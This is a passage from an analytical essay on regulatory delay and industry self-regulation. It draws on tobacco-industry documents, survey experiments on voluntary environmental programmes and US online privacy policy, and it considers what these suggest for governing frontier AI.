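Supporters of waiting stress how little lawmakers know about a technology early on, and add that rules become hard to change too. Companies redesign products to comply, and those that have paid for compliance may defend a poor rule because it keeps out competitors. The history of the EU's AI Act offers some support for waiting. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. Lawmakers could add one because they were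 still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If they had passed the original text quickly, they would have had to reopen it.

A small example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a new product has an even chance of being dangerous, and a year of study would settle whether it is. A rule would remove the danger at a cost of 60, which companies could not recover if the rule turned out to be unnecessary. If the product is dangerous, it will do harm worth 20 during that year and far more later.

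Acting now costs 60 in either case. Waiting costs nothing if the product is safe and 20 + 60 = 80 if it is dangerous, for an average of 40. The government is better off waiting, because it may never have to pay for the rule. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open the *option value* of waiting.

The table shows how the answer changes as the harm grows. In the last column, the study finds nothing and the government adopts the rule anyway.

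| Harm during the year, if the product is dangerous | Act now | Wait and learn the answer | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 110 |

If the year's harm exceeds 60, the government should act immediately, even though the rule may be unnecessary. Waiting is also the worse choice in every row if the study provides no useful information. Most real studies fall between providing no useful information and settling the question. With harm of 20, the delay is justified only if the study has a better than one-in-three chance of settling it.

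Waiting also looks worse when the technology spreads fast. If companies build so much on the product during the year that the rule's cost rises from 60 to 100, waiting costs (20 + 100) ÷ 2 = 60 on average, and its advantage disappears even with harm of only 20. People who ask for more time tend to leave out this half of Collingridge's dilemma.

A temporary rule can avoid part of the problem. Suppose that only 20 of the rule's original cost of 60 falls in the first year, and that the rule lapses if the study finds no danger. The rule then costs 20 for certain and has an even chance of costing another 40, for an average of 40. Waiting costs the same on average if the year's harm is 20, and more if the harm is greater. A rule that can expire or change makes an early mistake much less costly, though it also gives companies a reason to lobby for changes they don't need.

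Waiting is therefore justified only if it produces information that could change the decision. A request for more time should name the open question, the study that would answer it and the date the government will decide. Without such a date, study can go on for decades, as it did when OSHA studied silica without proposing a rule.

Companies often have the best evidence about their own products, but a company that gains from delay has little reason to hurry the research or publish bad results. A government that decides to wait can require companies to report what they find. This requirement is itself a binding rule, but it usually costs much less than a limit on the product.

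Self-regulation has supporters in the current debate over frontier AI. Londono (2026) discussed the White House accord of September 2026 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute published two weeks after the signing. Londono described the accord as charting a path toward a standard for self-regulation and called it "in many ways a positive step", but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. How well the accord works will depend partly on whether a company's breach could realistically lead to a law. If the government is also using the accord to gain time to learn, the companies will have to give officials evidence that officials could not get otherwise.

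## Did firms intend delay? The tobacco documents

To know whether a company entered talks to gain time, it helps to read what its managers told each other. Outsiders can rarely do that. Tobacco is the great exception, because litigation in the United States forced manufacturers to open their files. US states sued the companies in the 1990s. Minnesota's case ended in a 1998 settlement that made them disclose millions of internal papers, and a wider agreement with other states that year, the Master Settlement Agreement, opened more. Anyone can now search the papers online in a library at the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers had drawn almost 800 publications from them by the time of a review by Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*

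The tobacco documents are mostly letters, memos and plans that managers, lawyers and consultants wrote for one another. Researchers typically start with a keyword search, then follow up on the names and events they find. For *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*, Yadav and Glantz (2022) retrieved 1,982 documents this way and analyzed 103 of them.

### Voluntary codes in place of advertising laws

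In 1973, an official at British American Tobacco (BAT) wrote about a proposed voluntary agreement to keep tobacco companies' advertisements off Hong Kong television during children's viewing hours. The official wrote that the proposal would show the industry was doing something to discourage young people from smoking, then called it "a phony way of showing sincerity as we all well know", according to the reference work Tobacco in Australia.

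The remark is good evidence that the official did not expect the agreement to reduce smoking. It is weaker evidence of a plan to delay a law, since a company might make an empty gesture solely for its reputation. But *A phony way to show sincerity, as we all well know* (Knight and Chapman, 2004), which reviewed industry papers on Hong Kong from 1973 to 1997, found that companies had held up the government's first modest steps by drawing out their "cooperation" and then conceding points they considered minor.

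Hong Kong's first tobacco control law, the Smoking (Public Health) Ordinance, took effect in 1982, nine years after the remark. Tobacco advertising stayed on television until a ban in 1990. A confidential government memorandum, *Recommendations of the Broadcasting Review Board on Tobacco Advertising* (1986), records that the colony's Executive Council considered a ban in February 1986 and decided against an immediate one. The two television stations also wanted to delay the ban, because they earned about a tenth of their advertising revenue from tobacco. Knight and Chapman found that once the government became more active in the 1980s, the industry blocked only one of the government's initiatives.

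Others in the industry shared the Hong Kong official's low opinion of voluntary agreements. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 strategic plan written for a major British tobacco company. According to the paper, the companies knew that voluntary agreements did not work, and promoted them to prevent mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments.

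In Lebanon, a tobacco industry group put in writing how a voluntary code could help its members oppose legislation. The health minister had revived the idea of restricting tobacco marketing in 1994. In August 1995 the Middle East Tobacco Association invited its members to agree on a code they could use as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government" if anyone proposed further legislation. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* (Nakkash and Lee, 2009) quotes the invitation and traces what followed. The companies approved the code in 1996, promising not to direct cigarette advertising at minors. A bill drafted in October 1998 got no further than the Council of Ministers.

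In 2000 the minister of health was again discussing an advertising ban. Two advertising executives planned to approach him on a social occasion and suggest programs to prevent youth smoking. Meanwhile the industry would list the marketing practices it could give up, "preferably voluntarily". They hoped to "put the matter to bed" in this way "for many years to come".

This is a plan for forestalling. Unlike in false negotiation, the executives did want an agreement, and they may have meant to keep it, but they wanted it in order to prevent a law.

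In 1992, a Lebanese parliamentary committee began discussing stronger health warnings that would name cancer and heart disease, rotate, and cover a fifth of the packet. According to an industry document, the government had made no move to introduce them after discussions with tobacco companies and advertising agencies. The document described the continuing informal talks with the government as intended "to slow down the possible introduction of further legislation". The amendment passed in 1995 with a vaguer warning, no rotation and no fixed size on packets.

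Delay was probably not the companies' only motive in Lebanon. A former head of the country's tobacco control program told Nakkash and Lee that BAT and Philip Morris had asked for the government's support in ending tobacco advertising, and had warned that media companies would resist. A former president of the Advertising Association said the market leaders might want this because newcomers could not take customers from them without advertising. If so, the largest companies would have gained from some advertising restrictions, including binding ones.

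War and political instability also held up legislation in Lebanon. Members of parliament proposed a full ban on tobacco advertising in 2003. A committee rejected it in August 2004, after the state tobacco monopoly argued that the ban would cost the advertising business $20 million a year. In 2009 the country still had no restrictions on direct tobacco advertising.

### India's four-month study

In India, tobacco companies used a voluntary advertising code to oppose a specific bill. The cabinet approved a tobacco law with an advertising ban in September 1993, and the health ministry planned to introduce it in Parliament in December 1994. By then, three rival manufacturers had formed the Tobacco Institute of India with help from the multinationals that backed them, and the institute promoted the code ahead of the bill. A BAT manager in London steered the drafting of the code and consulted executives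 at RJ Reynolds and Rothmans. BAT also asked a diplomat at the British High Commission to recommend voluntary codes to the Indian government, and the diplomat urged officials to accept a voluntary agreement.

The institute rejected a version of the advertising code from the Advertising Standards Council of India that would have banned celebrity endorsements and pictures of models with cigarettes in their mouths. It released its own code in January 1996. Yadav and Glantz could not establish whether the companies followed it.

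By October 1994 the BAT director responsible for India knew that the bill would be a year late. The government withdrew the bill in early 1995. Trade unions, advertisers, members of Parliament and the government's own Tobacco Board, which promotes tobacco growing, had pressed for its withdrawal, and an election was coming.

The institute and its allies had also asked for an expert committee on the economics of tobacco. The health ministry agreed and gave the committee four months, until July 1995. The institute, with support from BAT and Philip Morris, then campaigned for a more "balanced composition". The ministry appointed a new committee in September 1996 and gave it another four months. It finished a first draft in October 1998 and its final report in May 2000, nearly five years after the original deadline. The report concluded that tobacco was India's biggest public health challenge.

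The request for a study therefore helped the companies even though the findings went against them. The study's four-month deadline should have protected the government against open-ended delay, but missing it had no consequences, and the bill did not return to Parliament when the four months were up.

In 2003 Parliament passed a law comprehensively restricting tobacco advertising. It took effect in 2004, a decade after the ministry had drafted the original bill. Yadav and Glantz attribute the ten-year delay to the industry, but other causes probably contributed. India had three prime ministers between 1996 and 1998 and general elections in 1998 and 1999, and tobacco growers and unions had their own reasons to oppose the bill. The dispute over the committee's membership can explain the roughly 14 months before the ministry replaced the committee. It is less clear why the new committee then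 took until 2000.

### The talks on the tobacco treaty

The companies' largest campaign was against the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which governments formally negotiated from October 2000. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 documents, judged 1,366 relevant and based their account on 119, of which 84 came from BAT.

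BAT worried from the start about the "pace with which the WHO process is moving". It discussed with Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds, Japan Tobacco and the German manufacturers' association how to slow the process. To do so, the companies called for an assessment of the treaty's economic impact, further consultation and more evidence, and encouraged some national delegations to ask for more time. The International Tobacco Growers' Association, which tobacco companies had set up and funded, was meant to persuade governments to request the impact assessment. A BAT manager wrote that the association was supposed to work for the company "at extreme arms length".

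BAT publicly complained of an "unprecedented failure to consult". The complaint could have been sincere. Weishaar and colleagues found that companies wanted consultation partly to get their arguments heard, as any business facing a new rule would, but also because it would take time. Granting more consultation would have served both purposes.

The documents show that BAT continued to question the WHO's mandate even though two legal analyses it had commissioned accepted that the WHO was competent to negotiate a tobacco treaty. Philip Morris spoke publicly of its "common ground" with the WHO while looking for allies who could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty. One of its consultants pointed out that delegates could be given proposals that would help many developing countries but seriously harm others. "Resolution of such issues is time consuming and often embittering", the consultant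 noted.

The companies also prepared an alternative to the treaty. Between 1999 and 2001, BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco's international arm worked on Project Cerberus, a plan for a worldwide voluntary code on marketing. The plan called for the code to emphasize preventing youth smoking and for an independent body to audit compliance. The companies announced their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards in September 2001 without the audit body.

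The auditor would have been the plan's closest thing to a costly signal, because it would have let outsiders catch a company breaking its word. Dropping it makes the offer look much less serious. The papers don't rule out another explanation, though, since three competitors had to agree on the text and Philip Morris often disagreed with the others about the treaty.

Cerberus did not prevent the treaty. The WHO's member states adopted it unanimously on 21 May 2003, and 168 parties signed it, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. The adoption came less than three years after formal negotiations began, which is quick for a binding international agreement. Hadii Mamudu, Ross Hammond and Stanton Glantz, quoted in SourceWatch's *Project Cerberus*, concluded that the companies failed to stop the treaty but kept promoting their standards as an alternative to it.

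The delaying tactics seem to have had little effect on the timetable either. Before a meeting in March 2000, BAT reported that Greece and Turkey thought the process was moving too fast, that the United States wanted more consultation, and that Japan and Russia favored more time. These governments may have listened to the companies or reached the same view for their own reasons. Weishaar and colleagues found no evidence that the tactics were particularly successful.

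The companies may have gained more time after the treaty was agreed. It came into force in 2005, but each country still had to ratify it and pass its own laws. *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* (Bialous, 2019) describes how companies tried to avoid or weaken those laws, often through voluntary agreements with governments. Argentina signed the treaty in September 2003 but had not ratified it by 2012. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that tobacco lobbyists blocked Indonesia from joining the treaty, and it links the industry's alliances elsewhere in the region to weaker marketing rules and later start dates.

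### How common voluntary codes were

Hong Kong, Lebanon and India might be unusual. Savell and colleagues tried to find out which tactics tobacco companies used most often against marketing rules. Their searches produced 1,754 articles, of which they kept 48. Each had to be in English, concern the years 1990 to 2013, and support its claims about the industry with verifiable evidence.

They then counted each tactic once per policy the companies had tried to influence, no matter how many articles described it. The table shows some of the results.

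| Tactic | Times identified |
|---|---|
| Lobbying policymakers directly | 23 |
| Promoting a voluntary code or self-regulation | 18 |
| Forming alliances with other industries | 15 |
| Suing or threatening to sue | 9 |
| Promoting a different regulation | 8 |
| Joining working groups with policymakers or advising them | 2 |

Voluntary codes were the second most common tactic, after direct lobbying, so the three cases were not unusual. Seven of the 18 examples were in Asia and two were in North America, even though eight articles covered Asia and 19 covered North America. The companies apparently relied on codes more in some regions than in others.

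As the last row of the table shows, researchers identified formal collaboration with policymakers only twice, both times in Europe. Direct lobbying also includes meetings, but the evidence that companies offered codes is much broader than the evidence that they sat on committees to slow them down.

Savell and colleagues call the counts a crude indication, because the totals depend on what earlier researchers chose to study. The review also overlaps with the case studies, since one of the 48 articles it covers is about Lebanon.

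### What the archive leaves out

The surviving papers are only a selection of the industry's records. US courts obtained documents from companies they could reach, so the archive contains little about state monopolies and local manufacturers. Nakkash and Lee could not consult the files of Lebanon's tobacco monopoly or its health ministry, so they conducted 20 interviews to fill the gap. Companies also withheld papers as confidential legal advice, including most of the legal opinions they had commissioned on whether the treaty conflicted with trade law. Researchers have fewer documents from the years of the treaty talks than from earlier periods.

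Researchers then narrowed the documents further by searching for terms such as "voluntary code" alongside the name of a country or a bill. Most of these researchers work in public health and want to help governments resist the industry. This method suits a search for obstruction, but it is a poor way to learn how often companies offered a code and meant it, or took part in a consultation that ended on time. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the industry's dealings with governments and checked how many involved a plan to delay, so the archive doesn't show how common such plans were.

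The people who wrote these documents also had reasons to exaggerate. A consultant who wants a contract will describe a plan as promising, and a manager may take credit for a delay that would have happened anyway. In 1970 a Lebanese advertising executive assured Philip Morris that a proposed restriction would be shelved. His business depended on tobacco advertising, so he had reason to sound confident. The restriction was shelved, but this does not prove that his lobbying was the cause.

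None of this casts much doubt on intent in the best-documented cases. The 1995 Lebanese letter and the discussions about slowing the WHO are hard to explain innocently, and they come from different years, countries and companies. The effect is less certain, because the companies' papers give limited help in estimating when a law would have passed without the tactic. The Indian committee is the closest to a proven effect, because the ministry had set a date and the institute campaigned before the decision to start again.

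### Industries without an archive

Weishaar and colleagues point to research reporting similar tactics in the alcohol, food, oil, chemical and pharmaceutical industries. The evidence for these industries is thinner than for tobacco. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, there is no equally comprehensive body of knowledge about how to counter any other industry that harms health.

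The tobacco documents show that large companies can plan delay over many years while appearing to cooperate. BAT and its allies asked for consultation, better evidence and an impact assessment, which companies acting in good faith also routinely request. An official who received these requests had no obvious way to tell whether they were meant to cause delay.

Tobacco manufacturers had an unusually strong reason to resist regulation, so their documents don't show that most companies making such requests want delay. Anyone who accuses another industry of stalling needs evidence about that industry.

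Such evidence may also be harder to find in future. Companies have known since 1998 that a court can publish their internal papers, and their lawyers have presumably told them to be careful about what they write. If another industry's archive were opened and contained no plan to delay, that would be weaker evidence than it might seem that its firms had not intended delay.

Even candid company documents usually become public too late to help the officials concerned. Hong Kong's government could not have read the 1973 remark about phony sincerity until litigation in the 1990s made such papers public. By then it had already banned cigarette advertising on television.

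## Do voluntary programmes weaken demand for law?

Tobacco companies offered voluntary codes hoping that governments would then see less need for a law. This works only if a code changes the minds of people who would otherwise demand the law or vote for it. Survey experiments can test this more directly than company papers can. Researchers tell randomly chosen people about a voluntary programme, then compare their support for a law with that of people who were not told, or with their own earlier answers.

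### Three groups and six proposed laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran the most extensive experiments, reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by surveying environmental activists, ordinary voters and government officials in the United States between 2013 and 2016. The activists included 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The public sample had 1,708 adults, and the first sample of officials had 923, including mayors, council members and legislators' staff.

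Each participant considered two or three of six strict environmental proposals. For each proposal, the researchers wrote a shallow and a deep version of a voluntary programme.

| Proposed law | Shallow program | Deep program |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| At least 60 miles per gallon for all new cars by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 miles per gallon |
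| Ban on genetically modified foods | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that may kill bees | Free training for farmers in safe use | The same training, and no sales to farmers whose crops attract bees |
| Ban on plastic containers for packaged food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban on wind turbines where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

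The researchers also varied the program's *breadth*, or how many companies took part. Every company in the industry joined in the broad version, while in the narrow version half joined and the rest did nothing. Participants gave their opinion of the law before reading about a program, after reading about one version of it, and again after reading about the other.

Some shallow programmes promised very little. One promised a fuel economy of 40 miles per gallon, close to the average that federal rules already required of carmakers' fleets by 2020. Another offered free training, which added only slightly to existing practice because neonicotinoids already had to carry labels with instructions for protecting bees.

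### Breadth mattered more than depth

The table shows how far support for the proposed laws fell, on a scale from 0 to 100, after participants read about the first programme on each issue.

| Group | All companies, deep | All companies, shallow | Half the companies, deep | Half the companies, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Petition signers | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
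| Officials | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Participants answered on a seven-point scale, where one step equals about 17 of these points. A deep program that covered the whole industry therefore moved the average activist slightly more than one step, for example from "strongly" to "somewhat" in favor.

A shallow programme had 60% to 75% of the effect of a deep one if every company joined. The general public also reacted more to full participation, and did not distinguish between deep and shallow programmes. This supports the critics' suspicion that an industry can reduce pressure for a law by committing to fairly little.

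In October 2016, Malhotra and colleagues surveyed another 608 officials and varied participation in smaller steps. Support for the law fell by 4 percentage points when half the companies took part, 2 at 55%, 4 at 75%, 8 at 95% and 14 at 100%. A few holdouts could therefore reduce the effect by more than 40%. Holdouts are likely, since each company may leave the effort to the others, as in Segerson and Miceli's model.

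Malhotra and colleagues wrote in a 2017 working paper that support fell "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the abstract of the published article, they wrote that they saw the effects "most strongly" when all companies joined, and this softer wording fits the data better. Audubon affiliates who had just read about a whole industry taking part barely reacted to the half-industry version, probably because it looked poor by comparison. Among those who read the half-industry version first, support fell by 6 to 8 points on the first issue they considered, compared with 17 to 19 points for full participation.

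Two features of the experiments may exaggerate the loss of demand for law. Five of the six proposals were bans, and someone who stops supporting a ban may still want a milder law. Participants were also asked to suppose that companies took the promised steps, but in practice people don't know whether a company will keep its promise.

### A replication that found much less

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) summarizes two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, a sample designed to be representative of the US population. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is a label for companies' work on social problems.) The experiments used real companies' publicity and laws that were under debate at the time.

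The first experiment tested whether learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste changed people's support for bills that would put a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support. They improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but did not make the company noticeably more persuasive when it took a position on a bill.

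For the second experiment, the researchers tried to make opinions as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, which few people have firm views on, and added an endorsement of Walmart's efforts by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

Kim and colleagues suggest that two opposing effects nearly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with higher support. If that is right, a voluntary programme might reduce support when the company openly fights the law, because the second effect would disappear.

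These results are consistent with the earlier experiments, because Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies and a program with partial participation had little effect in those experiments too. But a replication that Kim and colleagues ran alongside the Walmart experiment does conflict with them. In the replication, the whole industry acted, yet Kim and colleagues found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a manipulation check, a question meant to confirm that the description had registered, support fell by less than 2 points, a drop that was only marginally significant.

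Repeated questioning cannot explain why the replication's result was smaller. Asking people the same question before and after they read about a program could prompt them to change their answers, but the replication also questioned the same people more than once. Malhotra and colleagues had also checked for this problem in March 2018, with 2,016 participants in the neonicotinoid test and 2,012 in the tuna test. Support fell by about the same amount whether or not participants had given an opinion beforehand.

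The studies also tested different populations. The large drops in the table are among activists and officials, whom Kim and colleagues did not test. But the earlier experiments also found a substantial effect among the general public, so the difference in populations explains at most part of the difference in results.

Timing may also matter. By the 2020s, companies were heavily advertising their environmental work, and people who already assumed that an industry was acting would learn little from being told so. The replication was also part of a longer study on the same insecticides, and other material in that study may have influenced the answers. Neither explanation accounts well for the result among people who passed the check.

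The effect of voluntary programmes on the general public's demand for law is probably small and certainly unreliable. The larger effects among activists and officials have not been contradicted, but the evidence for them comes from one research team's surveys.

### Does exposing a weak program restore demand?

Campaigners often call a weak voluntary program *greenwashing*, meaning that a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested whether this accusation makes people want a law. The experiment, run in late 2019, included 2,112 Swiss adults. Half of the design concerned plastic packaging in shops and half emissions from imported cars.

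One group of participants read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about the companies' voluntary measures. Retailers, for instance, promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third group read the same description followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. According to the article on retailers, replacing plastic with paper did not help the environment, and shops were selling customers "a clear conscience".

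Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's belief that the companies' measures were effective by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. It hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. Support for making companies report on their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' claims, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Support for a law to cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars did not change significantly.

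The companies' claims had not significantly reduced support for a law, so there was little lost support for the accusation to restore. The result therefore doesn't show what effect the accusation would have after a voluntary programme that had weakened demand for a law.

Average results may also hide differences between groups. Left-leaning participants and those with strong environmental views became less supportive of government action after reading the companies' claims, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of people who read the neutral text. Right-leaning participants became somewhat more supportive when they read the accusation. These comparisons are exploratory, but they are consistent with the large drops among American activists. A voluntary programme may have the most effect on the people most likely to campaign for a law.

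Kolcava concluded that governments should not count on public anger to correct weak programmes. Instead, they should set ambitious targets and deadlines, and provide for binding rules if companies miss them.

### From opinions to votes

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that reading about a programme changed people's answers, but it is much harder to tell how that change would affect a bill.

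Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100 members. If 53 members support it, a voluntary programme that changes three of their minds defeats it. If 70 support it, the programme could change 19 minds and the bill would still pass. The same average shift in opinion can therefore defeat one bill and not another, and the average does not show whether the members who changed their minds were the ones whose votes mattered. A committee chair alone can also stop a bill by never scheduling a vote.

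Most of the officials in the experiments were not national legislators. Of the 923 in the first survey, 76% worked in local government and 11% (about 100 people, some of them staff) in federal government. Only one in eleven of the officials invited completed the survey. Malhotra and colleagues found no substantial difference between levels of government, but with so few federal participants, the survey could have detected only a large one. Most of the officials were also giving opinions on national laws they would never vote on.

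Participants answered within minutes of reading a short description, whereas an official deciding on a real bill hears from lobbyists, opponents and party leaders for months. This could erase the effect of a voluntary programme, or strengthen it if lobbyists keep citing the programme. Kim and colleagues point out that their studies do not show whether voluntary programmes make companies more credible to the regulators they lobby, or lead activists to pressure companies instead of asking for laws.

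Activists could have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because legislators hear from people who write letters and sign petitions far more often than from the average voter. If those people lose interest, a bill can lose momentum without any change in the polls.

A voluntary programme could also delay a law without changing anyone's opinion of it. In the formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility that companies will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A survey that asks only whether people support a law would not identify officials who support it but first want to see whether the companies' code works.

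### No direct test with AI companies

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' commitments reduce support for AI laws. Lundgren and Tallberg came closest in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI. People were only about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it put governments in charge instead of companies, while favoring safety over innovation made a difference of 12 points. People in the United States, China, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred government regulation, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

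The gap is much wider in American polls that present the choice directly. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The difference is partly due to method, since people who compare whole plans have to weigh several features at once. A large majority in a poll can therefore reflect a fairly weak preference.

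Americans also seem suspicious of the industry's motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 poll, 43% thought AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. But a third said they did not know enough to judge, and they might be easier to persuade.

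There is some evidence that favorable information can lower support for regulating AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found this effect among 2,142 Americans who read positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. However, those messages described the technology's effects rather than promises by the companies that make it.

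The White House accord of September 2026 would be a good subject for an experiment. Researchers could tell only some participants about the accord, then ask all of them whether they support a specific bill. The environmental experiments suggest that the accord's effect on support would depend heavily on whether people regard its six signatories as the whole industry.

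## Did talks postpone law? Online privacy in the United States

Online privacy in the United States is a good test of whether officials delay a law while they wait for the result of talks. Between 1998 and 2016, the federal government relied on talks with companies three times, and Congress passed no general privacy law. That alone doesn't prove the talks prevented one, since Congress fails to pass most bills with or without negotiations.

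### Self-regulation from 1998 to 2001

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, wanted websites to tell visitors what data they collect (*notice*), let them refuse further uses of it (*choice*), let them see and correct it (*access*), and protect it (*security*). A survey of about 1,400 sites in March 1998 found that 92% of commercial sites collected personal information, but only 14% told visitors anything about what they did with it.

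Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write privacy guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", as Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights* reported. In testimony that July, *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), the FTC then gave companies until the end of the year to show that they had broad and effective programs. Otherwise, it said, more government authority "would be appropriate and necessary". It also presented a model law that would make the four practices compulsory.

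More than 80 companies and trade associations quickly formed the Online Privacy Alliance, which published guidelines in June 1998 but neither checked whether members followed them nor penalized those that did not. Seal programs were stricter because a site had to accept monitoring before it could display the program's badge. By July 1999, the first seal program, TRUSTe, had more than 500 licensees, and a newer one from the Better Business Bureaus had 42 sites.

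The table combines the FTC's surveys of 1998 and 2000 with two that Mary Culnan of Georgetown University ran in 1999 with industry funding.

| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample: any statement about privacy | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Broad sample: all four practices | – | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: any statement about privacy | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest sites: all four practices | – | 22% | 42% |

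The jump from 14% to 66% exaggerates the progress, because the 1998 sample covered commercial sites of all sizes, while the later samples covered only busy sites. The figures for the busiest sites, which are easier to compare, suggest that companies readily posted privacy statements but were much slower to offer all four practices.

The deadline passed, and the FTC did not ask Congress for a general law. Its next report to Congress, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), described real progress on notice, and a majority of the commissioners decided to give companies more time. But by May 2000, the FTC had voted 3–2 to ask Congress for legislation. *Privacy Online* (FTC, 2000) reported that only 8% of sites in the broad sample displayed a seal.

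Swindle (2000), one of the two dissenters, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*. In his written dissent in the FTC's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace*, he attributed the low scores partly to the practical difficulty of offering access and security. The other dissenter, Thomas Leary, dissented only in part and still wanted a law requiring better disclosure, so four of the five commissioners favored some legislation.

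Swindle had a point about access. The FTC had asked a committee of 40 outside members what "reasonable access" meant, and the members could not agree. Some thought customers should be able to see everything a company held on them, including its guesses about their tastes. Others thought customers should see only the data that companies used for important decisions, such as whether to lend someone money.

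FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* reported that most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in acting. Three privacy bills came before the committee that year, but none became law.

In 2001 the new president appointed Timothy Muris as FTC chairman, and Muris withdrew the request. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". He argued that a recent law on financial privacy had produced a "blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices", that nobody knew what an internet law would cost, and that there was little reason to regulate websites more strictly than shops. The FTC would spend 50% more on privacy and enforce existing laws, including against companies that broke their own privacy promises.

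Muris also placed hope in the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a technical standard that let a browser compare a site's privacy policy with the user's preferences. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) reports that Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt the standard, and that thousands of websites posted bogus policies that got around its protections.

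Critics say that companies in these years built programs to avoid a law and then neglected them. *Many Failures*, a 2011 history by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, describes programs that "have been erected quickly and have faded after regulatory threats fade". The industry could answer that it did what the FTC had first pressed for, since nearly every popular site had a privacy notice by 2000, a response Muris called impressive.

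The talks delayed the FTC's request for a general online privacy law. In its 1999 report, the agency said it had not asked for one in 1998 because industry leaders had promised to regulate themselves. By comparison, the FTC asked for a law on children's privacy in June 1998, and the president signed one four months later.

A general law would have been much harder to pass, because it would have affected nearly every commercial website and had less emotional appeal. When the FTC asked for one, Congress failed to pass it in the 16 months before Muris's speech. A request in 1998 might have failed too, but because the FTC waited two years, it asked in an election year, months before its leadership changed. The talks may therefore have deprived the law of its best chance.

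### What Do Not Track did

The next attempt concerned advertising companies that follow people from site to site. When a browser opens a news page, it also contacts other companies whose advertisements or hidden code are on the page. A company with code on thousands of sites can recognize the same browser on all of them and build a profile of its user.

Do Not Track let users ask these companies to stop tracking them. Once a user made a choice, the browser added a short line to every request it sent, with a 1 if the user preferred not to be tracked and a 0 if the user allowed it. Without a choice, it sent no signal. The signal did not block tracking, and each company that received it had to decide how to respond. Even the final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), set no requirements for how a recipient should honor the request.

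Privacy groups suggested a national do-not-track list in 2007. The idea gained support in 2010, when the FTC's chairman called for an industry-led program and browser makers began to take part. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, opened a working group to define a do-not-track signal and decide what companies should do when they received it. The group was supposed to finish by July 2012.

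In February 2012, the advertising industry made a pledge at the White House. The announcement, quoted by W3C (2012), said that leading companies were "committing to use Do Not Track technology" from the consortium. *White House Announces Consumer Bill of Rights*, a law firm's summary, reported a nine-month deadline and said the companies delivered nearly 90% of online behavioral advertising, which is chosen based on people's browsing.

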